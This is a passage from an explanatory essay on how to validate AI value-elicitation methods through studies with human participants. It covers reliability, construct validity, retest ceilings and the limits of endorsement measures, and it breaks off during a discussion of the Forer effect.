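# Testing value-elicitation methods for AI systems with human participants: measures, sample size and threats to validity

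## What does a value-elicitation method produce, and what counts as success?

A value-elicitation method questions people, or observes their choices, and outputs a statement of their values for an AI system to use. This output, called a value set, can be a list, a ranking, a profile of scores or a graph, and it can describe one person (an individual value set) or a group (a shared one). Researchers develop these methods because a system that only follows instructions can do harm on its user's behalf, and because a short request leaves out much of what the user cares about. Whether a value set is good is an empirical question, which researchers mostly try to answer through studies with human participants.

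Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, recruited 500 Americans and asked them how a chatbot should handle contested questions. One participant considered what ChatGPT should say to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The participant first answered that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. The interviewer was GPT-4, instructed to look for the values behind such answers, and it asked for a decision in which faith had guided the participant. The participant recalled a pregnancy scare in college, then described growing in faith, thinking of how others would feel and turning to the Bible. After seven answers, the chatbot produced a card titled "Religious Adherence". Its one-line summary was that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs, followed by four things to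 pay attention to, including feelings of loyalty and the consequences of straying.

One participant replied "Yes exactly" to the chatbot, but added that the user must be a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot answered that the value card was personal and would not guide conversations with everyone. The participant rejected the card, received the same assurance again, and finally accepted it "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot recorded the value, but the transcript shows no amended card. The value then entered a shared graph, which the researchers propose as a target for training models that would also talk to Muslims and Buddhists.

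The method succeeded if the participant only had to say yes, but it failed if the card had to contain what the participant insisted on. Which standard applies depends on what a value is supposed to be and what the card is for.

### What researchers mean by a value

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines a value as what a person deems important, a belief as what a person takes to be true, and a preference as what a person selects over something else. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish values from goals and rules. A goal is often just a strategy for pursuing a value. A rule, such as following the word of a religious leader, specifies what people should do but not the good they hope to achieve by obeying it.

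Their own definition, taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is that values are criteria for choice that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants a place that is open and allows for intimacy. Only intimacy counts as a value, because the person wants to honour it, whereas opening hours are a practical matter. For interviews, the researchers define a value more precisely as a set of things that a person attends to in a certain kind of choice, where the person regards attending to them as part of living well. This precision lets them distinguish three values that all go by the name "honesty". One person watches for the limits of the evidence, another for ways a listener might misunderstand, and a third for a bodily sense that the words ring true.

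The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies the most relevant questionnaires, defines values differently, as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Yun and colleagues chose his theory partly because stable values make a good benchmark. Klingefjord and colleagues hold that values belong to contexts and that people revise them for the better as they learn. Suppose a person stresses tradition in an answer about abortion and curiosity in an answer about a child's homework. Under Schwartz's definition, the difference looks like measurement error, or at least noise around a stable profile, but under the contextual definition it may accurately reflect the person's values.

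Researchers also disagree on how many values there are. Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, compare six well-known models, whose counts include 9, 16, 36 and, for Schwartz, 58 values in ten categories. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 much-cited AI papers and found that most do not define values and use preferences in their place. This is more striking because they had already excluded papers that mention value alignment only in passing. However, their sample stops at 2024, and they scored the papers themselves with a rubric that they revised as they read, so another team might arrive at somewhat different counts. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, reports that definitions of value alignment itself are also often shallow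 and sometimes missing.

### The families of method

Questionnaires give respondents the least freedom in describing their values. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) consists of short descriptions of people, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how similar each person is to themselves. One version has 21 items, and a longer one has 57, three for each of 19 values. The resulting value set is a profile with one score for each value on the theory's list. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 participants filled in the 21-item version, and their profiles determined which pieces of AI advice counted as aligned with them. The advice concerned eight dilemmas, each of which set two of Schwartz's values against each other, such as benevolence and achievement. Profiles make people easy to compare, but they cannot include values missing from the list, and a high score on tradition provides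 little guidance on what a chatbot should write to the girl in the abortion question.

Choice-based methods record what people pick. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid labelers compare or rank possible replies, and developers use the results to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any new reply. Other researchers collect verdicts on written cases. The ETHICS dataset, for example, pairs short scenarios with labels such as "unacceptable". These methods produce a collection of judgements or a scoring function, and the values stay implicit. To turn either into a value set, an analyst must infer which values would explain the choices, and several different sets may explain them equally well. Smart and colleagues point out that this approach borrows from economics the assumption that behaviour reveals what people value.

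Some methods produce statements in the participants' own words. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project that Anthropic described in 2023, people submitted statements about how an AI should behave and voted on one another's. The statements with the broadest support became a constitution, a short list of principles for training a model. The shared statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Klingefjord and colleagues object that some of these statements are policies and others are vague hopes, and that two people who vote for the same statement may have different things in mind. They are promoting a rival method, but the examples support their objection.

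That rival, Moral Graph Elicitation, is one of the methods in which a language model interviews participants. To get past slogans, the interviewer can ask what the participant attends to in similar choices, what good a rule is meant to protect, what happened in some episode of the participant's life, or what an admired person would attend to. The individual value set is a card like the one above. Before the participant sees it, the software searches earlier participants' cards, and if a language model judges that one of them expresses the same value, the participant sees that card instead. To build the shared value set, participants read generated stories about a person who moves from one value to another and judge whether that person became wiser. A majority verdict creates a link between the two cards. The 500 participants, who typically spent 15 minutes on the process, produced a graph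 of 85 values and 100 links.

Researchers can also infer values from chat logs without asking about values. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, writing about 159 messages each on average. A language model then extracted the topics they raised, placed each near a part of life such as work or leisure, and rated how positively the person spoke of it from −7 to +7. It also predicted the person's scores on Schwartz's 19 values. The resulting value set is a graph of topics with a profile of these scores. An attraction of this method is that participants don't have to theorise about themselves. However, the model can use only what they happened to write, and participants objected when it made too much of a passing remark.

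### Validation without an answer key

There is no answer key for a person's values, and each possible substitute has an obvious defect. Participants' own judgments of a method's output may partly reflect politeness or a wish to finish. Their behavior depends on money, habit and opportunity as well as on their values. Questionnaires have errors of their own, and friends see only part of a person's life.

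Psychologists who built personality tests faced the same difficulty, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out a way to proceed. If researchers have an independent criterion they trust, they can correlate test scores with it. If no criterion is fully adequate, they have to treat the quality being tested as a construct, an attribute they postulate and can observe only through its effects. They then work out what else should be true if the test measures that attribute, and check whether it is.

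Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an invented test, X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Either would explain the correlation, so the researcher needs findings that the two interpretations predict differently. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, although a test of ambition should correlate with both. These near-zero correlations are as informative as the high ones because they rule out the ambition interpretation.

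The example of a scale for attitudes toward the church applies almost unchanged to the "Religious Adherence" card. Churchgoers should score higher on such a scale than people who stay away, and if they did not, the scale's validity would be in serious doubt. A perfect split between the groups would also be suspicious, because church attendance is only a crude sign of the attitude. Similarly, participants who end up with strongly religious cards should on average differ from others in religious practice, with plenty of exceptions.

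A poor criterion can still be a place to start. People first took mercury seriously as a measure of heat because its readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch. They came to trust the thermometer over touch after finding that observers agreed well on its readings and that measured melting points were nearly constant. In research on value sets, participants' endorsement might serve as a similar first check. But a new elicitation method would have to show comparable agreement and regularity before anyone used it to overrule what people say about themselves.

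Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it, rather than to the test itself. He uses "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, in words or numbers, of persons or groups, so the term covers both values cards and moral graphs. He names two main threats. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out part of what it is meant to capture, as the card leaves out the restriction to Christians. In construct-irrelevant variance, the measure is affected by something unrelated to what it is meant to capture. This would happen if the content of the cards depended on how fluently participants write or on the interviewer's favourite phrases.

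Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), turned these ideas into a working procedure. The researcher writes out the claim, lists every inference that leads from people's responses to the intended use, and examines whether the chain is complete and each link plausible. For the card, the chain would run roughly as follows:

- a second interview would have led to much the same card;
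- the card expresses what the participant cares about, and the chatbot did not put it there;
- it holds for questions other than abortion;
- a chatbot that followed it would give replies of which the participant approves.

Each link implies something that a study can check. Kane adds that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, and that evidence for an interpretation does not validate a use. The case shows why he is right to separate interpretation from use. The card may be sound guidance for the participant's own chatbot, since the participant agreed to roughly that, but the transcript shows that the participant refused to have it guide a chatbot that serves everyone. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, goes further and argues that support for a score's meaning and support for its use are incompatible concerns that should not share the word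 "validity". Anyone who wants an AI system to act on a value set needs both kinds of evidence, whatever they are called.

Four terms recur in such studies. Reliability is the consistency of a measure. For value sets, its most important form is test-retest reliability, or how closely the same person's results agree when the procedure is repeated. A method that told everyone that family matters would be perfectly reliable but useless. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Internal validity is the degree to which a study can show that the factor the researchers varied caused the difference they observed. If participants prefer their own card to a stranger's, and their own card is also longer, the study can't show whether ownership or length explains the preference. External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for other people, questions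 and settings. It is still unknown whether the results from the 500 Americans and their three questions generalize in this way.

### Six criteria for an alignment target

Klingefjord and colleagues define success from the developer's side. They want an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training a model, and they require six properties of it. It should be fine-grained enough to give clear guidance in a particular situation; generalizable, so that its values transfer to situations nobody asked about; and scalable, so that it contains wiser values as more people take part. The other three requirements are political. The target should be robust, so that a resourceful outsider can't easily sway it; legitimate, so that the people affected by the model recognise and endorse the values in it; and auditable, so that people can inspect how it came about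 and which values shaped a given reply.

Legitimacy is the easiest of these to test with participants, because researchers can ask them about it directly. But participants can speak only for themselves and only about what they have seen. The researchers acknowledge that full legitimacy would also depend on how the public judges the behaviour of models trained on the graph.

A user study can also test generalizability, but the result is hard to interpret on its own. In the 2024 study, participants picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own. This could mean that the values transfer or that the cards are vague enough to fit anything. Testing whether the cards are fine-grained would distinguish these explanations. The researchers offered sample dialogues but no participant data on this. A simple test would be to give one card to several people who have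 never met its owner, ask which of two replies follows it better, and see whether they agree.

Studies with human participants can test robustness only partly. The researchers found that participants whose opening answers sounded ideological were as satisfied with their cards as the rest, but nobody in the study tried to sway anyone. A more direct experiment would show a persuasive message to a random half of the participants before the interview and compare the two halves' cards. Testing resistance to bribery and hacking requires other methods, and the researchers left those threats for later work. To test scalability, one can rebuild the graph from increasingly large subsets of participants, as the researchers did, but someone must then decide which values are wiser. They used relevant life experience as a proxy for wisdom, which is reasonable but open to dispute. They argued for auditability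 from the structure of the graph. A user study could test it by asking people to trace a chatbot's reply to the value behind it.

None of the six properties requires that a person would receive the same card if they repeated the process, or that the card fits anything else true of them. A target could have all six and still be based on cards that describe their owners badly, as long as the owners liked them.

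### Claims and the observations that would refute them

In a fuller test, researchers break "this value set is good" into separate claims and state in advance what would count against each. Three devices make this possible. A foil is a value set that is not the participant's own, which researchers show to test whether people can tell the difference. A held-out judgement is a participant's answer to a case that was not used to build the value set. A baseline is a simpler source of predictions or values, such as the majority's answer, that the method must outperform.

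The measures in such tests need validating as well. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a questionnaire on how far people perceive a system as sharing their values, and tests it on 601 people with six scenarios, from an autonomous car to a medical care robot. Its scores measure people's impressions, and a system can make a good impression while serving someone poorly. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that when two measures disagree, the fault may lie in either one or in the idea of what they both measure. The observations below therefore count as refutations only if the comparison measure is sound and the study is large enough to have detected a difference.

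| Claim about the value set | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| **Stable:** the same person would give the same values again. | After a few weeks without any major change in their lives, people repeat the procedure, and their second value set resembles their first no more than it resembles a stranger's. |
| **Recognised:** people can see that it is theirs. | Participants endorse a foil as readily as their own value set, or cannot pick their own out from among foils. |
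| **Predictive:** it carries information about new cases. | It predicts a person's held-out judgements no better than a baseline does, or no better than another participant's value set. |
| **Consistent with other evidence:** it fits what independent sources show about the person. | It is unrelated to questionnaire scores and conduct that it ought to track, or it tracks something irrelevant, such as how much the person wrote, just as closely. |
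| **Useful to an AI system:** a system that follows it serves the person better. | Participants who do not know which reply is which rate replies guided by their value set no higher than replies from the same system with a foil or with no value set. |
| **Representative:** a shared value set speaks for the group it is meant to cover. | New participants from that group keep naming important values that it lacks, or some part of the group rejects it far more often than the rest. |

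## Would the same person give the same values again?

Test-retest reliability limits every other measure, because results that fluctuate from one occasion to the next cannot agree closely with anything else. Suppose the participant who received the "Religious Adherence" card had repeated the interview two weeks later and received a card about compassion. A developer would not know which card to follow, and there would be little point in asking whether either card predicts the participant's choices.

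### Kidney choices repeated over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people some of the same moral choices on different days. In each scenario, participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients in Study One differed in expected life gained, child dependents, past alcohol consumption and serious crimes. Those in Study Two differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Participants saw 60 scenarios a session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six scenarios appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers intended three of these to be easy and three to divide people, and shuffled the layout so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

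The two studies recruited 30 and 82 people online, but many dropped out, and the results cover only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions. Stability was the percentage of times a participant chose the patient they favoured more often in a scenario, so it could range from 50% to 100%. In Study Two, it averaged at least 99% on each of the three uncontroversial scenarios, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. Stability was higher on Study One's controversial scenarios (89.7% to 95.3%), but participants largely agreed on two of those three.

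Individuals varied widely around these averages. On the controversial scenarios their scores ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six repeated scenarios. The measure slightly overstates consistency, because the researchers identified a person's usual answer from the same responses they scored. Someone who answered by tossing a coin on each of 20 occasions would score about 59% on average, not 50%.

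To see where the inconsistency came from, the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up the weights for each patient. Participants' choices were less stable when the two totals were closer (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43 on the controversial scenarios). Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. Stability was 93.1% over all repeated scenarios and 92.1% when the researchers kept only responses that took nine seconds or more. On the controversial scenarios, participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one of them.

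Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from participants wavering when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues add that some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients. If so, they could pick a different patient each time without changing how they decide. A value set that recorded the tie would describe them correctly, even though their choices look unreliable.

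An AI system would use a model of the person rather than six repeated answers, so the researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In Study Two, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model learns from so few answers, and even models of simulated participants who applied one fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%. Models of different people agreed on 73.4%, which suggests that participants agreed with their earlier selves only about six percentage points more than with other participants. This gap probably understates how much individuals differ, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise than the single-session models.

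### Later studies with larger samples

A follow-up by an overlapping team reproduced the main findings. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions of kidney choices and analysed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three. Depending on the scenario, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time. They were again less stable on choices they found difficult, and less stable if they weighed many features. Neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

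Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found similar inconsistency in answers to questions about policies and candidates. They asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, 23% of respondents changed their answer. This rate is close to what the kidney results would predict, though those results count how often people depart from their usual answer. A person who does so 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time.

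Jenke and King tried various filters for respondents and better wording for four questions from a national election survey, but found no significant effect on instability. They conclude that much of the instability comes from randomness in human decisions, rather than missing opinions or bad questions. A related presentation, *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, links the randomness to time on task and mind wandering. Most of the surveys used options built from randomly combined attributes, much like the descriptions of the kidney patients, so the similar format may partly explain why the figures are so close.

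### Four reasons why two value sets differ

Results can vary for more reasons when a method interviews people and writes a text than when it asks them to choose between two patients. Participants may change their minds or answer carelessly, an adaptive interviewer may ask different follow-up questions the second time, and a language model may summarise the same answers differently. If researchers only repeat the whole procedure after two weeks, they see the combined effect of all four and cannot tell which one to fix.

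The summarising model is the cheapest to check because the test requires no participants. Researchers can feed one saved transcript to the model 20 times and compare the value sets, then vary the instructions or the model. Because the model can make the same mistake every time, several people should also read the transcript and code its values without seeing the model's output. Researchers can then check whether the model's value sets match the readers' codes as closely as the readers' codes match one another.

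Matching a single human reader may be a low bar. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 people rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. The average rank correlation between two readers of the same post was only 0.20, even though all had completed training and passed a qualifying test. GPT-4o did slightly worse, at 0.165. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value themselves predicted whether they saw it in a post. An interview transcript gives readers more to go on than a post does, but a single reader is still not an adequate standard.

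The interviewer could have a large effect on whether a person gives the same values again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built an AI system that held two-hour voice interviews with 1,052 US adults. It asked an average of 82 follow-up questions, with a standard deviation of 54, so some participants had a very different interview from others. The researchers later repeated the surveys but not the interviews, so their data can't be used to measure how much a second interview would have changed the result. A new study could measure this by randomly assigning half of the returning participants to hear the same questions as in their first session and the other half to have a new adaptive interview. If value sets change more in the adaptive group, the extra change is due to the interviewer. Some of the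 old follow-ups will make no sense after a new answer, so researchers should repeat only those that stand alone.

Carelessness is harder to separate from ordinary wavering. Attention checks catch the worst cases, and participants can reread their answers right away and correct slips. In Study Two of the kidney research, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases for each repeated scenario. This suggests that few of the inconsistent answers were slips that people noticed. Changes of mind should produce more disagreement between answers given two weeks apart than between answers given on the same day.

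The following example uses invented numbers for a method that scores people on tradition from 0 to 10. The variance is the average squared difference between a person's repeated scores and their mean score.

| What the researchers repeat | What can differ | Variance within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction from one saved transcript | The model's summary | 0.2 |
| The same questions, later that day | The summary and the participant's care and wavering | 0.5 |
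| A fresh adaptive interview, later that day | All of the above and the interviewer's questions | 0.9 |
| A fresh adaptive interview, two weeks later | All of the above and the participant's views | 1.1 |

If the sources of variation act independently, subtraction gives variances of 0.2 for the summary, 0.3 for careless or wavering answers, 0.4 for the interviewer and 0.2 for changed views. Suppose lasting differences between people have a variance of 3.3. Reliability is the share of total variance due to these differences, so it is 3.3 / (3.3 + 1.1) = 0.75. Averaging five extractions per transcript would cut the summary variance to 0.04 but raise reliability only to 0.78. Asking everyone the same questions instead would raise it to just over 0.82, but might lose what follow-up questions reveal.

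### Comparing value sets written in free text

All of this requires a way to tell how similar two value sets are. Numerical scores are straightforward to compare, but comparing two cards written in prose takes judgement, and each of the usual methods can give misleading results.

Human judges can read pairs of cards and decide whether they express the same value. They understand that "honesty" can refer to different things, but a lenient judge will match almost any two cards about kindness. Judges should therefore see pairs from the same person mixed with pairs from different people, without knowing which is which. If a method reuses earlier participants' cards, as Moral Graph Elicitation does, researchers should also compare the drafts, because two interviews could lead to an identical card even if the drafts differed.

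Embedding similarity is faster. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and software can calculate how close two lists are. But because one model writes all the cards, they share a format and stock phrases, so cards from different people may look alike. The scores can also miss small but crucial differences. For example, a card about encouraging users in their faith would probably score as nearly identical to one that adds "but only with fellow Christians". A raw similarity of 0.9 therefore means little. A more informative measure is how often a person's second card is closer to their own first card than to other people's cards on the same question.

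When the value set is a ranking or a profile, researchers can calculate a rank correlation, which compares the order of the values. This works badly if most values score zero. Epstein and colleagues point out that two profiles that each contain 18 zeros and a single 1, in different places, correlate at about −0.05, although they agree on 17 of the 19 values. If both profiles consist entirely of zeros, they agree perfectly, but their correlation is undefined because the calculation requires variation.

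Rank correlation can also make a method look better than it is. If nearly everyone puts kindness above power, any two people's rankings will correlate. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which compares the answers of simulated and real people, therefore calculates two kinds of correlation. One compares a person's real and simulated answers across many items, which captures the shape of their profile. The other compares answers to a single item across people, which shows whether those who score higher than others in reality also do so in the simulation. A retest of value sets should include both, because a method that gave everyone the same sensible ranking would have a perfect correlation across items but could not distinguish one person from another.

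### The best score a perfect method could reach

Unstable answers also limit how well any method can predict them. A person who gives their usual answer to a two-option question 86% of the time, about the rate for the controversial kidney scenarios, will give the same answer on two independent occasions 76% of the time. This is the probability of giving the usual answer twice plus the probability of giving the unusual answer twice (0.86² + 0.14²).

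A perfect predictor would score higher than the 76% retest agreement. It would always name a person's usual answer and be right 86% of the time, because only the person's answer would vary, whereas both answers can vary in a retest. The ceiling is therefore 86%, not 76%. A method that is right 70% of the time achieves 81% of what is possible (70/86), but dividing by the retest agreement gives it a score of 92% (70/76). The same division gives a method that is right 80% of the time a score of 105%, above the supposed maximum.

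For questions with two options, retest agreement *r* can be converted into the ceiling with the formula (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2. This assumes that everyone is equally stable, but people differ. On the scenario with an average stability of 86.4%, the standard deviation was 14.4 points. Two answers from the same person would therefore agree about 81% of the time, rather than the 76% expected if everyone were equally stable, because many participants hardly waver. Estimating the ceiling from several repeats per person is safer than deriving it from an average.

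The best-known example of dividing by retest agreement comes from Park and colleagues. They gave a language model each participant's interview transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, as that person would. Participants took the survey themselves and repeated it two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the original headline figure, 85%, was the model's accuracy as a percentage of the participants' own retest agreement. Many readers took it for the share of answers that the model got right. On the same scale, simulations given only a person's demographics reached about 70%.

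The current version of the study uses a newer model and reports the raw figures. Participants gave the same answer on retest 79.5% of the time, and the interview-based simulations matched 69.4% of their answers, or 87% of retest agreement. But guessing the sample's most common answer to every question, with no information about the individual, would have matched 59.3%, or 75% of retest agreement. Normalised accuracy therefore makes the interviews look more informative than they are.

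These questions often have more than two options, so the formula above does not apply, but we can still bound the ceiling. Suppose a person's most likely answer has probability *p*. The person gives it twice with probability *p*², so retest agreement is at least *p*². It is also at most *p*, because whatever the first answer was, the chance of repeating it is no greater than *p*. The ceiling therefore lies between the retest agreement and its square root, here between 79.5% and 89%, provided that people's views did not change between the tests. The accuracy of the interview-based simulations was between 78% and 87% of the ceiling. They closed between a third and a half of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the ceiling.

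Later researchers can make such calculations without collecting their own retests. The public dataset Twin-2K-500, used in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, covers 2,058 Americans who did 17 experimental tasks and repeated them in the final wave.

### How unreliability weakens correlations

When the results are scores instead of right and wrong answers, unreliability lowers correlations in a predictable way, which statisticians call attenuation:

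observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose tradition scores have a reliability of 0.75 from the interview and 0.80 from a questionnaire, and the underlying attributes correlate at 0.60. Researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.60 × √(0.75 × 0.80) = 0.46. Even if both instruments measured the same thing, the expected correlation would be only 0.77. Measurement error therefore explains part of the low correlation, and researchers who ignore it will underestimate how much of what the questionnaire captures is also captured by the interview.

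Dividing by the square root reverses the effect. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulations that used both interviews and surveys correlated at 0.64 with participants' answers on questions with ordered options, and at 0.74 after correction. Participants' own answers correlated at 0.76 between the two occasions. These figures imply that the model's answers correlated at about 0.98 between runs, so nearly all of the correction was for inconsistency in the participants' answers. This is an encouraging sign that a model's answers are repeatable, although picking from a fixed set of answers leaves a model less room to vary than writing a values card.

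The corrected figure can also be misleading. It estimates how well two error-free measures would correlate, but an AI system has to use the value set with its errors. To judge how useful the value set is, researchers should correct only for the unreliability of the questionnaire, which in the example gives 0.46 / √0.80 = 0.52 rather than 0.60. If some people changed their views between sessions, the retest understates how reliable the instrument was on the day, and the corrected figure will be too high.

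### How long to wait, and when change is learning

Jenke and King name three conditions for a clean retest: nothing relevant happens between the two occasions, participants do not remember the first one, and those who drop out are no more or less stable than those who stay. A short gap makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. Memory was apparently not a problem for their type of question within a single survey, since none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study they cite mentioned seeing a question twice. But people will remember telling an interviewer about a pregnancy scare, and may repeat the story to be consistent.

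Two weeks is a reasonable compromise for the interval between measurements of attitudes. Park and colleagues compared participants' consistency over two weeks on 131 survey questions with estimates from panels that interviewed people every two years, and their participants were more consistent on 108 of the questions. Dropout is a concern because 28% of the people the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first wave did not complete the second. If people whose answers waver are more likely to drop out, the method will look more reliable than it is. Some participants should also repeat the procedure on the same day, because otherwise it would be unclear how much the two weeks mattered.

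Klingefjord and colleagues expect people to revise their values for the better, and a good method should register such revisions rather than treat every change as an error. In the larger kidney study, about half of the participants gave consistent answers to the repeated scenarios and came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and that it is impossible to tell which from choices alone. Clear cases of revision may be rare over short periods. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which the same person gave different scores to an identical chatbot reply, and classifies only one (2%) as a change in a genuine preference.

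A third session helps to distinguish real change from random fluctuation. If people's answers only fluctuate around a fixed tendency, then among those who switched between the first and second sessions, the third answer will match the second exactly half of the time, however stable they are. If clearly more than half of the switches persist, some people have really changed. Researchers can also show participants their two value sets, without saying which is older, and ask which one they stand by and why. Someone who chooses the later set and gives an illness or a long conversation as the reason has probably learned something, although people are good at inventing reasons, and the first interview may have prompted the change.

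If people's answers change between sessions because they have revised their views for reasons they stand by, the system should give more weight to their latest answers. If their answers have merely fluctuated, combining all the sessions will describe them better than the latest answers alone.

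## Does it mean much when people agree with their value set?

A value set that stays the same each time it is elicited can still be wrong, and the quickest way to check it is to show it to the participant it describes. Endorsement, a participant's statement that a value set expresses what they care about, is the most common measure in this field. It is easy to collect, and participants know things about themselves that no observer does. But people agree with many descriptions of themselves, so a high endorsement rate means little until researchers know how many participants would have agreed with a different value set.

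### What the participants in the 2024 study endorsed

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: the Christian girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a question about what weapons the 6 January rioters had used. The interview ended in a values card, which participants could edit until it satisfied them, and 97% got as far as a card.

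The researchers report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Their survey asked whether "the values you submitted and voted for" expressed what the participant cared about, and they counted a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. The question covers both the participant's own card and other people's cards, so someone who liked only their own, or only the others, had no good way to answer.

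Participants also saw their card between two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. In the main text, 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix reports what seems to be the same figure, but as the share of participants with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be a much stronger result, since a person can find a ranking fair and still prefer a lower-ranked value. Nobody saw a card in a made-up position, so it is unclear how many participants would have called their card's position fair wherever it was placed.

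For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations on Polis, the platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. One asked participants to help pick a chatbot's rules, as the original project had, and reused 25 of its opening statements. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question, including whether participants trusted the process and whether their contributions expressed what they cared about.

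This comparison favours the interview for reasons mostly unrelated to the cards. Someone who has just spent 15 minutes answering questions about their own life has reason to feel heard, whatever the card says. In the abortion deliberation, the researchers also seeded the Polis voting with 25 opening replies from the interview study. People tend to open with rules and slogans, which the interviewer is supposed to get past, so the Polis voters started from material the researchers consider inferior. To measure the card's effect, a study would have to give everyone the same interview and vary only the card.

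The 2024 study comes closest to doing this in the cases where the software reused an earlier participant's card instead of drafting a new one. If about 485 people each reached one card and the final graph contained 85 cards, then roughly 400 people were represented by a card first written to describe someone else. When the researchers checked these replacements with participants, 95% felt that the card represented them well. The matching may have worked, and these people may share values. But the result also shows that people readily accept a card the chatbot did not write for them, and the study did not test how they would have reacted to a bad match.

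### Cards that fit other questions equally well

In an extra step, participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the values they thought wise to apply in their own. They selected cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, because participants should have selected values tied to one situation only in that situation. However, vague cards would produce the same result.

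The way the software chose the cards, described in a footnote, weakens both interpretations. The software took the 12 cards with the highest share of votes and the 12 newest, ranked them by how close their embeddings were to that of the participant's own card, and showed the six closest. Participants therefore saw popular or recent cards that resembled their own, rather than typical cards from another scenario.

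Suppose that only one in ten parenting cards makes sense as guidance on abortion. A similarity filter will tend to select the cards that do, and participants will then pick parenting cards as often as abortion cards. Equal rates are therefore compatible with broad generality, but they do not demonstrate it.

The filter also makes it hard to argue that the cards fit anyone. Each participant saw cards selected to suit them, so a high rate of acceptance would not have shown that the cards suit everybody. Participants passed over more than 60% of the cards, even though all of them resembled their own cards, which suggests that they drew distinctions. But people may also stop after choosing two or three cards from a list of six, however many they like.

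Researchers could settle much of this by drawing cards at random from each scenario, adding a few that independent judges consider irrelevant to the question, and comparing how often participants pick each kind. If the values generalise, participants should choose relevant cards from any scenario and leave the irrelevant ones. They should pick irrelevant cards nearly as often as relevant ones if the cards are merely vague.

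### The personal validation effect

Psychologists have known for decades that people accept vague or generic descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire on topics such as hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches consisted of the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a news-stand astrology book. They included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life".

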